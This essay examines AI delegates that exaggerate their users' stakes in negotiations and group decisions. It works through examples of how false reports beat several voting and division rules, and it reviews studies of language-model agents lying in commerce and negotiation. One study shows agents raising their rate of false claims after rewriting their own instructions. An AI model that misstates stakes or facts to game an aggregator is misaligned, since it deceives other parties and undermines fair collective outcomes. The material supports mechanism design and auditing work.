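# AI delegates that exaggerate what is at stake for the people they represent

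## Delegates, stakes and the system that adds them up

People have begun to let software agents bargain and state preferences for them. These agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent that does this for one person is called a delegate, and the person is its principal, or user. The result of many negotiations and group decisions depends on how much each side claims to care, so a delegate can benefit its user by exaggerating how much the user cares. Economists and voting theorists studied the same incentive in people long before AI delegates existed.

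Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a harmless example. In December 2025 the company ran a marketplace where agents running on Claude, its AI model, bought and sold belongings for employees of its San Francisco office without checking back with them. One employee, Rowan, wanted an agent that talked like a cowboy who was down on his luck and would be so much happier if he just got the item it was negotiating for. When the agent was looking for a bicycle, it posted that one "would just turn everything around for this poor, tired cowboy".

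Rowan's request left a blank for the item, so the agent would have made the same plea for a toaster, and a seller could learn nothing from it about how much Rowan wanted a bike. The plea was a joke among colleagues and probably fooled nobody. Taken seriously, though, it is a claim about stakes, meaning how much better or worse one outcome is for a person than another, as a quantity and not only a ranking. Exaggeration means reporting stakes larger than the true ones, or claiming an interest in something the principal does not value. The plea fits this definition because the agent agreed to buy a ten-year-old folding bike, which is unlikely to turn anyone's life around.

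### Principals, delegates and aggregators

In Project Deal, two delegates settled each sale between themselves. A group decision usually also needs an aggregator, the system (often itself an AI model) that combines everyone's reports into one outcome. The aggregator follows a decision rule, a published procedure that turns the reports into an outcome and any payments. Economists call this procedure a mechanism, as does *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a study of language-model agents in auctions and matching.

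*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) formalises the arrangement as a group of people, a proxy for each of them, and a decision mechanism with which the proxies interact. A proxy represents a person if its behaviour leads the mechanism to the same outcome as the person's own behaviour would have. This is a natural criterion, but if a person would have exaggerated at the meeting, a proxy that meets it may have to exaggerate as well. A designer who wants proxies to be honest with the group as well as faithful to their users therefore has to require honesty separately.

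The delegate and the aggregator can each also fail without any exaggeration. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences determine an action from cases where they don't. A delegate with this fault may act on its own guess and present it as the user's wish. The paper's examples of aggregators are tools for deliberation and for participatory budgeting, in which residents choose how to spend public money. When the residents' preferences are incomplete, a model that confidently produces an overall answer reports a consensus they never reached. Someone judging a suspicious outcome should rule out both faults before blaming anyone for inflated claims.

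### Why a decision might weigh intensity

Suppose three households share a yard and are deciding whether to build a workshop in it. The workshop is worth +30 to Ana, −10 to Ben and −12 to Caro. Each figure compares the workshop with leaving the yard as it is, and includes the household's share of the building cost. If each household had one vote, the workshop would lose by two to one. But the stakes add up to 30 − 10 − 12 = +8, so the workshop goes ahead under a rule that approves any project with a positive sum.

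The usual argument for the sum is that the winners could compensate the losers. If the figures are amounts of money, Ana could pay Ben 11 and Caro 13 and still be 6 ahead, leaving all three households better off than with no workshop. Ben and Caro could not make a similar deal to stop the project, because together they would pay at most 22 and Ana would want at least 30. The head count doesn't reflect this because Ben's vote has the same weight whether the workshop costs him 10 or 1.

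There are three objections to adding up stakes. First, the rule does not make Ana compensate anybody, so Ben and Caro may lose 22 between them just so that Ana can gain 30. Second, some matters arguably should not be open to outbidding. If the workshop gave off fumes that made Caro's child ill, many people would reject the idea that a large enough number from Ana settles it. Third, adding up stakes gives people a reason to exaggerate, which a head count does not. Under a head count, Ben has one vote however bitterly he complains, so he gains nothing by overstating his complaint. A rule that responds to intensity has to rely on claimed intensity, because claims are all that an aggregator receives.

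### Why nobody can read stakes off a scale

The total of +8 relies on figures that no one in the yard has. Ben knows roughly how much the noise would bother him. Ana sees him frown at the plans, but he would be about as likely to frown that way over a loss of 3 as over a loss of 30.

Ben's own delegate may not know much more. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices traded books through Claude agents. Each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes and also ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, while a random order would agree on about half. Anthropic calls this result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be. But to report stakes, a delegate also has to know how much its user prefers one book to another, which is much harder to learn from a chat than a ranking. So a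 delegate can greatly overstate the stakes without intending to gain by it. Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall mostly to what the agents did not know about their participants, and much less to how they traded.

Better interviews would help with that, but not with a second difficulty, which is that stakes have no natural common unit. A person's choices can reveal how their own stakes compare with each other. Say Ana is indifferent between a new kitchen for certain and a coin toss that brings the workshop on heads and nothing on tails. Then the workshop is worth exactly twice the kitchen to her, and enough questions like this would establish the ratios between all her stakes. But 15 for the kitchen and 30 for the workshop describe her choices just as well as 150 and 300 do. In general, if a function u describes someone's choices among gambles, so does a·u + b for any positive a and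 any b.

The multiplier a doesn't affect the choices of a single household, but it can decide the outcome when the households' figures are added together. Tripling all of Ben's figures changes none of his choices, yet it makes his stake in the workshop −30 and the sum −12. An observer who watched the three of them choose among gambles for a year could not tell which multipliers are right.

In practice, designers impose a unit. The obvious one is money. Ana's stake is then the most she would pay for the workshop, and Ben's is the least he would accept to put up with it. The workshop figures are best read this way. But 30 may be a week's food for one household and a trivial amount for another, so adding up money values favours whoever has more money. Designers can also give each household the same number of points to spread over several decisions, which assumes that every household cares equally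 in total. Both conventions can be sensible, but neither is a measurement, and people who dislike an outcome will be entitled to argue about the unit.

Rowan's agent used both kinds of language in one post, offering up to $100 for the right bike alongside the plea. Unlike a plea, a price has a unit, and a seller can hold the buyer to it. But $100 was the budget Anthropic had given every participant, so sellers could learn more from it about the experiment than about Rowan.

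### When honesty is the best report

Since the aggregator cannot observe stakes, it has to ask, and the answer it gets depends on what the rule does with answers. A truthful rule is a decision rule under which an honest report is each participant's best choice whatever the others report. In symbols, let v be a participant's true stake in the project, r any report that the participant might make, and R the reports of everyone else. Let x be 1 if the project goes ahead and 0 if it does not, and let p be the participant's payment; both depend on the reports. The rule is truthful if, for every participant,

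v·x(v, R) − p(v, R) ≥ v·x(r, R) − p(r, R), for every v, every r and every R.

The left side is what honesty brings and the right side is what some other report brings.

The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 20 to one bidder. Bidding 25 instead of 20 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 20 and 25, and then the bidder wins but pays more than the item is worth to them. Bidding 15 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 15 and 20, and then the bidder loses an item they could have bought for less than 20. Bidding 20 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals bid.

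Simple addition without payments fails the condition, as one case shows. If Ana and Ben report honestly and Caro reports her true −12, the workshop goes ahead and she loses 12. If she reported −21 instead, the sum would be −1 and the workshop would not go ahead.

Three features of the definition matter for anyone who relies on it.

- The inequality allows ties. Writers on voting call the property strategyproofness, and when *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves it for a model with two parties, the result is that honesty weakly dominates any misreport: no false report does better, though some may do equally well. A false report that changes nothing can therefore cost nothing, and a delegate may still make it.
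- The definition compares one participant's reports while the others' stay fixed. Two delegates that change their reports together fall outside it.
- It describes incentives and makes no promise about behaviour. The agents in *Engineering Simplicity* had a known best strategy whatever the others did, namely to bid the true value or submit the true preferences, and the researchers still had reason to ask whether a different interface would improve the agents' choices.

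### What changes when a delegate does the reporting

Ben can exaggerate without a delegate, but a delegate may make it easier. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents make preferences easier to elicit, which presumably makes false reports easier to produce as well as true ones. A delegate can also calculate how large a claim to make, though not yet reliably. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents with full information often misreported to their advantage under one assignment rule and to their disadvantage under another. A delegate may also be more willing to exaggerate because it doesn't have to meet Ana in the yard the next morning, as Ben does, though how readily models exaggerate is an empirical question. The same model can also run behind all three households' delegates, which makes it easier for their reports to become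 correlated.

### How far the use of delegates has got

Most delegates that the public can use in late 2026 are shopping agents. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) lists Meta and OpenAI among the companies releasing them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay at checkout, is starting with a limited number of adult subscribers in the United States, who can review the item and total before approving a purchase. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet* reports that Meta's agent, Muse, has over 10 million users, and that DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents. Retailers differ on whether to allow these agents. Amazon blocks outside agents, while Walmart has announced accounts that let an agent buy on its own up to a limit the customer sets, such as $50 or $200, as tv3.lt's *Pirks už jus, bet su jūsų nustatyta riba*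 reports.

An agent that pays a posted price has no occasion to overstate its user's stakes, so the number of people using shopping agents is a poor measure of exposure to exaggeration. An agent that haggles does have occasion to, and consumer products are getting close to haggling. The Business Times column *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes how Muse offered to phone an internet provider and ask for the retention team in order to lower the bill. Retention teams try to keep customers who might leave, so an agent on that call could easily exaggerate how close its user is to leaving.

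Negotiation between AI delegates on both sides is mostly at the stage of pilots and experiments. Project Deal had 69 participants, all Anthropic employees who volunteered, and Anthropic said the project's hands-off arrangement does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents. Project Swap was also internal to the company. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, but in simulated scenarios such as employment and rental contracts.

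Delegates that report to an aggregator on behalf of a group, as in the workshop case, are further off. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned language models to stand in for people in a consensus-finding task and present the result as showing that this is feasible. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) introduces its benchmark by saying that agents "may be asked to participate in collective decisions", and this tentative wording is accurate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multiagent systems as still in their infancy.

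The other arrangements are still proposals. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, envisions a society in which many agents act as faithful representatives, each holding its user's private information and negotiating on the user's behalf. NDTV Profit, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about norms for agents whose users have conflicting interests. One idea under consideration is for an agent to carry a digitally signed document that verifies its user's instructions and objectives and the rules that bind the agent. The signature could show that Ben had authorised a claim of −10, but not whether the workshop would really be that bad for him.

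## Working out what an exaggerated report gains

A false report can benefit the principal only through the outcome it brings about. Its gain is therefore the value of the outcome under the false report minus the value of the outcome under the honest one, with everyone else's reports unchanged and both outcomes valued at the principal's true stakes. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out payments, the gain is v·x(r, R) − v·x(v, R), and a rule is truthful when this is never above zero. The three rules below take reports of intensity without charging for them, and a delegate can make the gain positive under each.

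### Adding up the reports

In the workshop case, the honest reports were +30 from Ana, −10 from Ben and −12 from Caro, which add up to +8. If Ben's delegate reports −20 instead, the sum is −2 and the workshop does not go ahead. The false report gains Ben 10 and Caro 12, the losses they avoid, while Ana loses the 30 she would have gained. The inflation ratio (reported stakes divided by true stakes) is 2 here, but 1.8 would have been enough to stop the workshop.

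Ben's claim worked because he was pivotal, meaning his report changed the outcome. His delegate did not have to know this in advance. Let S be the sum of the other households' reports, here 18. An honest report of −10 stops the workshop whenever S is 10 or less, and a report of −20 stops it whenever S is 20 or less. The two reports therefore lead to different outcomes only when S is above 10 and at most 20, and Ben prefers the false report's outcome in all of those cases. His expected gain is 10 times the probability that S falls in that range. A bigger claim widens the range and can never make him worse off, whereas an overbidder in a second-price auction risks paying more than the item is worth.

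Ana's delegate can do the same arithmetic. Against −20 and −12 it needs more than 32, so it reports 33, and Ben's delegate then goes to −22. With no limit on the figures, this never settles, because Ben or Caro can always stop the workshop with a larger claim and Ana can always revive it with a larger one still. If reports arrive one after another, the last one decides the outcome. If they arrive together, each delegate does best to report the largest number it can think of, and the numbers no longer reflect what is at stake for each person.

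Suppose the aggregator therefore accepts only reports from −100 to +100. Each household now does at least as well by reporting the limit in the direction it favours as by reporting anything else, whatever the others report. Ana reports +100, Ben and Caro report −100 each, and the sum is −100. With a limit of L, k households in favour and m against, the sum is L·(k − m), which is positive exactly when more households are in favour than against. The rule has become a majority vote, and it rejects the workshop even though the true total is +8. Changing the limit doesn't help, because raising it makes the numbers bigger without changing the result, and lowering it to 10 would cut Ana's honest 30 to 10 even if nobody exaggerated.

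Adding up the reports amounts to a majority vote if every delegate exaggerates, but the result can be worse if only some do. Suppose ten households would each lose 9 from a project and report this honestly, while an eleventh would gain 5 but its delegate reports 100. The reported total is +10, so the project goes ahead, although the true total is −85 and a majority vote would have rejected it by ten to one. When only some people have delegates that exaggerate, adding up the reports gives those people most of the power.

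### Scaling everyone's scores to the same range

An aggregator can stop this kind of inflation by rescaling each person's scores so that their favourite option counts 1 and their least favourite counts 0. An option's score becomes (u − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where u is the figure reported for it. Multiplying all of Ben's figures by three now has no effect. But with only two options, rescaling removes all information about how strongly people prefer one to the other. Each household gives one option 1 and the other 0, so the workshop loses by two to one even if everyone is honest. With more options, the scores of those between a person's best and worst still reflect some of that intensity.

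That is also where a delegate can still exaggerate. Three people, Dev, Ella and Finn, are choosing among sites A, B and C for a shared office, and their honest scores are these:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ella | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Finn | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

A wins, which is Ella's worst result. If her delegate raises B's score from 0.7 to 1, B's total becomes 2.1 and B wins. Any score above 0.9 would have been enough. The result's true value to Ella rises from 0 to 0.7. Rescaling can't detect the exaggeration, because her new scores look like those of someone who is indifferent between B and C.

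Ella's delegate went to the end of the scale, and delegates in any large election have a reason to do the same. Dev's honest scores (1, 0.6, 0) are a mixture of two extreme sets of scores, 60% of (1, 1, 0) and 40% of (1, 0, 0). When there are many voters, one person's scores hardly affect how likely any two options are to be nearly tied, so the expected benefit of a set of scores is proportional to the scores. The expected benefit of Dev's honest scores is therefore the weighted average of the benefits of the two extremes. That average can't exceed the benefit of the better extreme, so he loses nothing by submitting the better extreme instead.

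Núñez and Laslier (2014) proved a theorem to this effect in *Preference Intensity Representation*. They call a ballot extremal if it is neither a form of abstention nor a mixture of other available ballots. They show that two additive rules with the same extremal ballots, up to rescaling, are strategically equivalent in large elections. The extremal ballots of score voting give each option either 0 or 1. These are also the ballots of approval voting, where people mark as many options as they like and the option with the most marks wins. So for strategic voters in a large election, scoring each option on a hundred-step scale is equivalent to marking it yes or no.

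Which options should get the yes? Janson and Smith (2024), in *Better-Than-Average Uniform Random Variables and Eulerian Numbers*, answer this for a voter who knows nothing about the others. If U_j is the voter's true value for option j, Ū the average of those values, n the number of options and p the small chance of swinging the result between any given pair, a ballot with marks s_j changes the expected value of the winner by

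p·n·Σ s_j·(U_j − Ū).

A voter should therefore give a 1 to every option above their own average and a 0 to every option below it. Dev's average is 0.53, so he approves B as well as A. Ella's is 0.57, so she approves B and C, as her delegate did. Finn's is 0.5, so he is indifferent about approving B. Three voters are far too few for the formula's assumptions to hold, but if they used it anyway, B would at least tie with A, Dev's favourite, partly because Dev approved B.

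Better information would change Dev's ballot. According to Janson and Smith, an informed voter should typically approve every option worth more than the expected value of the winner. If Dev's delegate learns that the real contest is between A and B, and thinks each equally likely to win, that expected value is 0.8 for Dev, so the delegate should not approve B, which is worth 0.6. If Finn's delegate also learns this, A wins by 2 to 1. Even this informed version of the rule is only a rule of thumb. Janson and Smith give a case with values of 10, 6 and 0 in which a voter who follows it approves the top two for an expected 4, when approving only the favourite would bring 5.

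Núñez and Laslier note that their results do not hold for small electorates, and committees are likely to be among the first places people try delegates. Suppose Dev's delegate thinks the two other voters' totals for A, B and C are either (0, 1.2, 1.5) or (1, 1.5, 0). If it gives B a score of 0.4, B narrowly beats C in the first case and A narrowly beats B in the second, which is the best Dev can do in each. A score of 0 would let C win the first case, while either a score of 1 or the honest 0.6 would let B win the second. A moderate score in a small group may therefore be just as calculated as an extreme one. *Overstating* (2010), an earlier working paper by the same two researchers, adds that finer grades do not much change which options can win, even in small electorates.

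Score voting is also very sensitive to a few strategic voters among many sincere ones. *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (Darlington, 2018) constructs elections in which one candidate has a 10% lead under sincere scoring and 1% of the voters can overturn it. For example, suppose 55 of 100 voters rate A nine points above B on a scale from 0 to 100, and 45 rate B nine points above A, with other candidates at the ends of the scale. A leads by 90 points. If one supporter of B switches to 100 for B and 0 for A, B gains 91 points on A and wins.

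### Dividing several issues between two sides

Negotiations usually involve more than one issue, so the parties can trade what they care less about for what they care more about. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor's adjusted-winner procedure does this by formula for two parties. Its advocates have proposed it for divorce settlements and border disputes, among other uses. Each party spreads 100 points over the issues, and each issue goes to the party that put more points on it. Each party then adds up the points it put on the issues it won. The party with the higher total hands over issues, or fractions of them, until the totals are equal, starting with the issue on which the ratio of its points to the other party's is lowest.

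*Some Results on Adjusted Winner*, by Pacuit, Parikh and Salame, gives an example with three goods. Ann assigns them 10, 65 and 25 points, and Bob assigns them 7, 43 and 50. Ann starts with the first two goods, worth 75 points to her, and Bob starts with the third, worth 50 to him. She then gives Bob all of the first good and about 7% of the second, which leaves each of them with 60.2 points.

Ana and Ben are dividing the use of a garage and a garden, which they can share by the day. Ana's true points are 80 for the garage and 20 for the garden, and Ben's are 30 and 70. Ana gets the garage and Ben gets the garden, so she leads 80 to 70. To equalize their points, she gives Ben a share t of the garage such that 80·(1 − t) = 70 + 30t. The solution is t = 1/11, which gives each of them about 72.7 points.

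Suppose Ben's delegate instead reports (75, 25), pretending that Ben wants the garage nearly as much as Ana does. Ana still gets the garage and Ben the garden, but Ben now appears to have only 25 points. To equalize the reported totals, Ana gives up a share t of the garage such that 80·(1 − t) = 25 + 75t, which is 35%. In true points, Ben gets 70 for the garden and 10.6 for his share of the garage, or 80.6 in total, and Ana is left with 51.6. Ben gains 7.9 points by understating how much he values the garden.

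If the delegate goes too far and reports (85, 15), Ben wins the garage but loses the garden and has to hand back part of the garage. His true total is then 18.2. The table shows how Ben fares with different reports, and what would have happened if Ana's true points had been (70, 30).

| Points Ben reports for the garage | Ben's true total if Ana has 80 on the garage | Ana's true total in that case | Ben's true total if Ana has 70 on the garage |
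|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (honest) | 72.7 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| 60 | 78.6 | 57.1 | 76.9 |
| 75 | 80.6 | 51.6 | 20.7 |
| 79 | 81.1 | 50.3 | 20.1 |
| 85 | 18.2 | 51.5 | 19.4 |

Ben's total climbs towards 81.25 as his report approaches Ana's 80, and drops to 18.75 just beyond it, so getting close to the largest gain requires a good estimate of Ana's report. If Ben's delegate thinks that Ana puts either 80 or 70 on the garage, reporting 75 beats honesty only if the delegate is more than about 86% sure that she puts 80. A more cautious report needs a less precise estimate. Reporting 60 beats honesty in both cases, and if Ana puts 80, it brings Ben about two thirds of the largest possible gain. The delegate only has to know that Ana puts more than 60 on the garage, which it could probably guess if she owns two cars.

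Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, prove that this pattern is general. An honest party always receives at least half of its own points, whatever the other reports. Against an honest party, the other can get arbitrarily close to its best possible result by reporting points very close to the honest party's own. Pacuit and colleagues' results help explain why. Two identical reports give each party exactly 50 points by its own report, so the more closely Ben's delegate copies Ana's report, the closer she falls to her guaranteed 50, while Ben gets whatever extra the difference in their true tastes makes possible.

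Ana's delegate may be exaggerating too. If Ben's delegate reports honestly, Ana's could report (35, 65) and get her 85.2 points. But if Ana's delegate reports (35, 65) while Ben's reports (75, 25), the procedure gives Ben the garage and Ana the garden, and each has 27.3 true points after the adjustment. Each would have had 72.7 if both delegates had reported honestly, and an honest report would have secured either person at least 50, whatever the other delegate reported. Pacuit and colleagues conclude that honesty may not always be the best policy here but is the only safe one.

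Aziz and colleagues are more reassuring about delegates that know each other's preferences. They show that, with a suitable tie-breaking rule, there is always a pair of reports in which neither party wants to change its own report, and that any such pair preserves at least three quarters of the value that honest reports would have produced. However, the guarantee does not cover disasters like the one with the garage and the garden, which happen because each delegate misjudges what the other will report.

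Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, ran a trading game that bears on whether a delegate could supply the estimate. Three players traded coloured chips for nine turns. The chips were worth different amounts to each player, and those values were private. The researchers compared 216 people with language models and with simple statistical agents. A statistical agent assigned a probability to every combination of values the other players might have, ruled out combinations that were inconsistent with the offers they accepted or refused, and proposed the trade it expected to gain most from. These agents earned the most in every version of the game. GPT-4o did about as well as people, Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, and both tended to make offers that conceded too much.

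The agents in this game gained their advantage by making well-chosen offers and did not have to report their values, so the game is only indirect evidence about exaggeration. It does suggest that a delegate can learn a useful amount about the other side from a few refusals. The concessions are weak evidence about delegates in late 2026, because both models date from 2024 and a newer model could run the statistical agent's calculation as a program.

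### Whether manipulation can be too hard to work out

A designer cannot always remove the gain by choosing a better rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, provided at least three options can win and no one person always gets their way. Under any such rule, for some combination of rankings, somebody does better by submitting a false one. Gibbard's version covers other kinds of ballot too, so collecting scores instead of rankings doesn't solve the problem. A rule can avoid the theorem by offering only two options, as the head count in the yard did, or by using chance, payments or restrictions on what people may want.

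The theorem establishes only that an opportunity to gain from a false ranking exists somewhere. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) points out that a designer can learn little from this about how often voters have such an opportunity or how hard it is for them to recognise one. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick raised the hope that difficulty could be a defence against manipulation, and a long series of results followed. They show that under certain rules it is NP-hard to determine whether a voter can get a chosen candidate elected by a false ranking, which means, roughly, that no known method solves every case without the work growing explosively as the election gets larger.

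But a hardness result of this kind concerns the worst cases, and often only elections in which the number of candidates can grow without limit. A delegate that knows the other ballots can try every possible ranking and keep the one that gives the best result. There are 720 rankings of six options and about 3.6 million of ten, which a computer can still check quickly. Computation is therefore not much of a barrier to such a delegate in the decisions that a committee or a household makes.

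Not knowing the other ballots is a more serious obstacle, and Holliday and colleagues tested it. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, to vote strategically under eight voting rules, with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received the values its voter placed on the candidates and limited information about the electorate, such as how many first places each candidate had or who would win if everyone voted sincerely. It then output a ranking to submit as the ballot. They measured the average gain over sincere voting as a share of the gap in value between the voter's best and worst candidates.

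The most useful information was just which candidate would beat which in each head-to-head contest. With that alone, large enough networks learned to gain under all eight rules in two of the three ways of generating voters' preferences. Knowing the margins as well added little for most rules. One of the eight was Nanson's rule, for which manipulation is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow. The networks still gained under it, but they never faced more than six candidates.

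The gain depended heavily on the voting rule. The networks easily exploited the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their place in each ranking. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, held up well against networks with limited information, but a manipulator who knew every ballot could gain quite a lot by exploiting it. The most resistant rules overall were minimax, which picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and a related rule called Split Cycle. When the researchers placed voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map of opinion, even the best networks failed to gain under minimax, Split Cycle or the Nanson rule.

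Some resistance to strategic voting therefore remains, but it depends on what a delegate knows. Instant runoff's resistance may be especially fragile, since it shrinks as the manipulator learns more. Darlington, who favours minimax, argues that strategic voting under it works only in special circumstances, and requires roughly as many cooperating voters as the margin to be overcome and accurate knowledge of how others will vote. Delegates could make these two requirements easier to meet by acting together and estimating the other ballots. Holliday and colleagues studied one manipulator among sincere voters and left open what happens when everyone votes strategically.

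Delegates' mistakes, such as the self-defeating misreports in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, give some protection. It would be unwise to rely on this for long, because a delegate that can't reason well about a rule verbally can still write a short program that tries every report to find the best one.

The hardness results and the experiments with networks concern rankings, so they give little reason to think that a useful exaggeration of stakes is hard to find. Under simple addition, the best false report is the largest one allowed, and a delegate needs no computation or information to find it. Under scaled scores and adjusted winner, a delegate must estimate the other reports to find the best false one. A designer has some control over how easy that is, because publishing a straw poll or a running total before the reports are final gives every delegate the estimate.

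## Measuring whether delegates exaggerate

A delegate that could gain by exaggerating may still report honestly, so finding out how often it exaggerates requires observing its reports. The basic measure is the inflation ratio, reported stakes divided by true stakes, which is 1 for an honest report.

### Equal and unequal inflation

Suppose all three delegates in the yard exaggerate by a factor of 1.8. They report +54, −18 and −21.6, which add up to +14.4. This is 1.8 times the true total of +8, and the workshop still goes ahead because the total is still positive. When all delegates exaggerate by the same factor, the total grows by that factor and its sign does not change.

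If Ana's delegate inflates by a factor of only 1.2 while the other two keep to 1.8, the total is 36 − 18 − 21.6 = −3.6, and Ana loses the workshop even though her delegate exaggerated too. Simple addition weights each person's true stake by their ratio. If a is Ana's ratio and b is the ratio of the other two, the workshop goes ahead when 30a is more than 22b, or when b is less than about 1.36 times a. If Ana's delegate were honest, her neighbours' delegates could stop the workshop by inflating by only 1.4.

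An auditor should therefore compare the delegates' ratios with one another as well as average them. Ana lost when the average ratio was 1.6, but a ratio of 5 would have done no harm if all three delegates had shared it.

Equal inflation is harmless only if it applies to every figure in the comparison. Suppose the landlord would have to spend 10 to move a drain, and allows the workshop only if the households' total is higher than that. The true total is +8, so he should refuse. With a common ratio of 1.5, the reported total is 12, and he moves the drain for a project that isn't worth it. A city that compares residents' claimed benefits with a builder's quote would have the same problem.

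The ratio is undefined when the true stake is zero, so if a delegate invents an interest, the auditor has to record the claimed amount instead. When people spread a fixed number of points over several issues, each issue needs its own ratio. Ben's delegate put 75 points on the garage and 25 on the garden when his true points were 30 and 70, so its ratio was 2.5 for the garage and 0.36 for the garden.

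### Facts, limit prices and stakes

Ben's delegate could mislead the others about a fact, his limit price or his stakes. A limit price, or reservation price, is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. The delegate could claim that a surveyor expects the workshop to crack the garden wall, when no surveyor came. It could claim that Ben would want at least 25 to put up with the workshop, when he would accept 10. Or it could claim that the noise would make his life unbearable, when it would only be a nuisance.

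Others can check the surveyor story by asking the surveyor. Checking the limit of 25 requires knowing Ben's mind, unless an experimenter gave the delegate its limit in writing. The word "unbearable" is harder still to check, because even someone who knew exactly how Ben felt would have to decide how bad something must be to count as unbearable. Experimenters mostly count false facts and false limit prices, which they can compare with a written record.

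A limit price is a stake measured in money, because it is what a deal is worth to someone compared with no deal. A false limit price therefore has an inflation ratio, but whether the ratio is above or below 1 depends on whether the seller or the buyer is lying. A seller who would accept 8 and claims to need 12 has a ratio of 1.5. A buyer who would pay 12 and claims a limit of 8 has a ratio of 0.67, because a buyer who haggles gains by seeming to care less. In a group decision without payments, people gain by seeming to care more. A buyer's delegate that lies about its limit has therefore shown that it will misstate stakes, but not that it will overstate them.

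### False statements of fact

The largest study of ordinary messages between competing agents is by Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. They analysed 2,583 emails from 20 simulations, each lasting a simulated year, in which agents managed rival vending-machine businesses at the same location. The agents ran on 13 models. Each agent's score was its own profit, and its instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. A language model labelled the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulator's log.

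Of the emails, 12.6% were classified as misaligned, a category that covers false factual claims, manipulation, threats and proposals to fix prices. About 65% of these were false factual claims. The rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, though some models sent very few emails. Model versions from the same company differed from each other more than the company averages did, so a designer would learn little from vetting delegates by brand.

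Many of these false claims may have been mistakes. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their banking records, and 73% of those claims came within a simulated day of the agent looking at the records. Li and colleagues also read summaries of the agents' reasoning. Among 131 emails with false factual claims, their main judge found none with a stated intent to mislead in the reasoning, and two other judges found only four and five in slightly smaller sets. But the summaries may leave out intent, and the main judge also found 69 emails that had looked innocent but whose reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation. The distinction matters somewhat to an aggregator, because honest mistakes should err in both directions and partly cancel out, while self-serving claims add up.

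The best-supported pattern was reciprocity. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high (95% interval 1.25 to 2.18) when at least one of the counterparty's last five emails was misaligned, and the result held under several statistical methods. If delegates reciprocated exaggerated stakes in the same way, they would push up each other's inflation ratios. The exaggerators' ratios might even move closer together, which would do no harm if the stakes were simply added up, but anyone with an honest delegate would fall further behind.

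The other associations were weaker. Agents that were low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email, but when Li and colleagues used labels from judges made by other companies, the odds ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 and the intervals included 1, which means no association. They found no link with falling revenue, but the interval was wide (0.28 to 2.45), so a substantial link in either direction is still possible. Misaligned emails became less common over the simulated year, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

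Rates are much higher in negotiations where each agent has private instructions. For *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected over 25,000 transcripts of agents negotiating with each other in scenarios adapted from business-school courses. In the tournament between 13 models, pairs negotiated a price, the terms of a job offer or a licence. A separate model compared each agent's messages with its instructions and counted the lies. Gemini 3 Pro told about 0.40 lies per message, GPT-5.2 about 0.34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 0.32 and Grok 4 about 0.11.

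The count includes invented facts and false limits, such as a misstated budget, but excludes opinions, preferences and vague phrases like "budget is tight". This leaves out almost anything a delegate might say about how much its user cares. An agent could have falsely told a recruiter that its client would be heartbroken to start in July instead of June without adding to the count.

Even plain lies can only be measured roughly. Eight models that judged the same transcripts agreed only weakly (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though the one Zhu and colleagues used for their figures matched human annotators fairly well, with a correlation of 0.755. Rates also varied a lot with the setting. o4-mini told 0.06 lies per message when there were several issues to trade and 0.47 when there was only a price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent negotiating only over price has few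 arguments besides uncheckable claims about costs and rival quotes. But Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 0.48 with several issues to 0.24 with only a price, so this can't be the whole explanation.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents lie about their own abilities. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two service providers bid for a client's job. Each bidder had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based only on the bidders' public statements. When the instructions did not mention deception and each agent made a single proposal, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions.

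The agents then reflected on a session and rewrote their own instructions. Ying and colleagues limited them to one revision to isolate its immediate effect. GPT-5's share of wins rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. Both shares rose for all six models.

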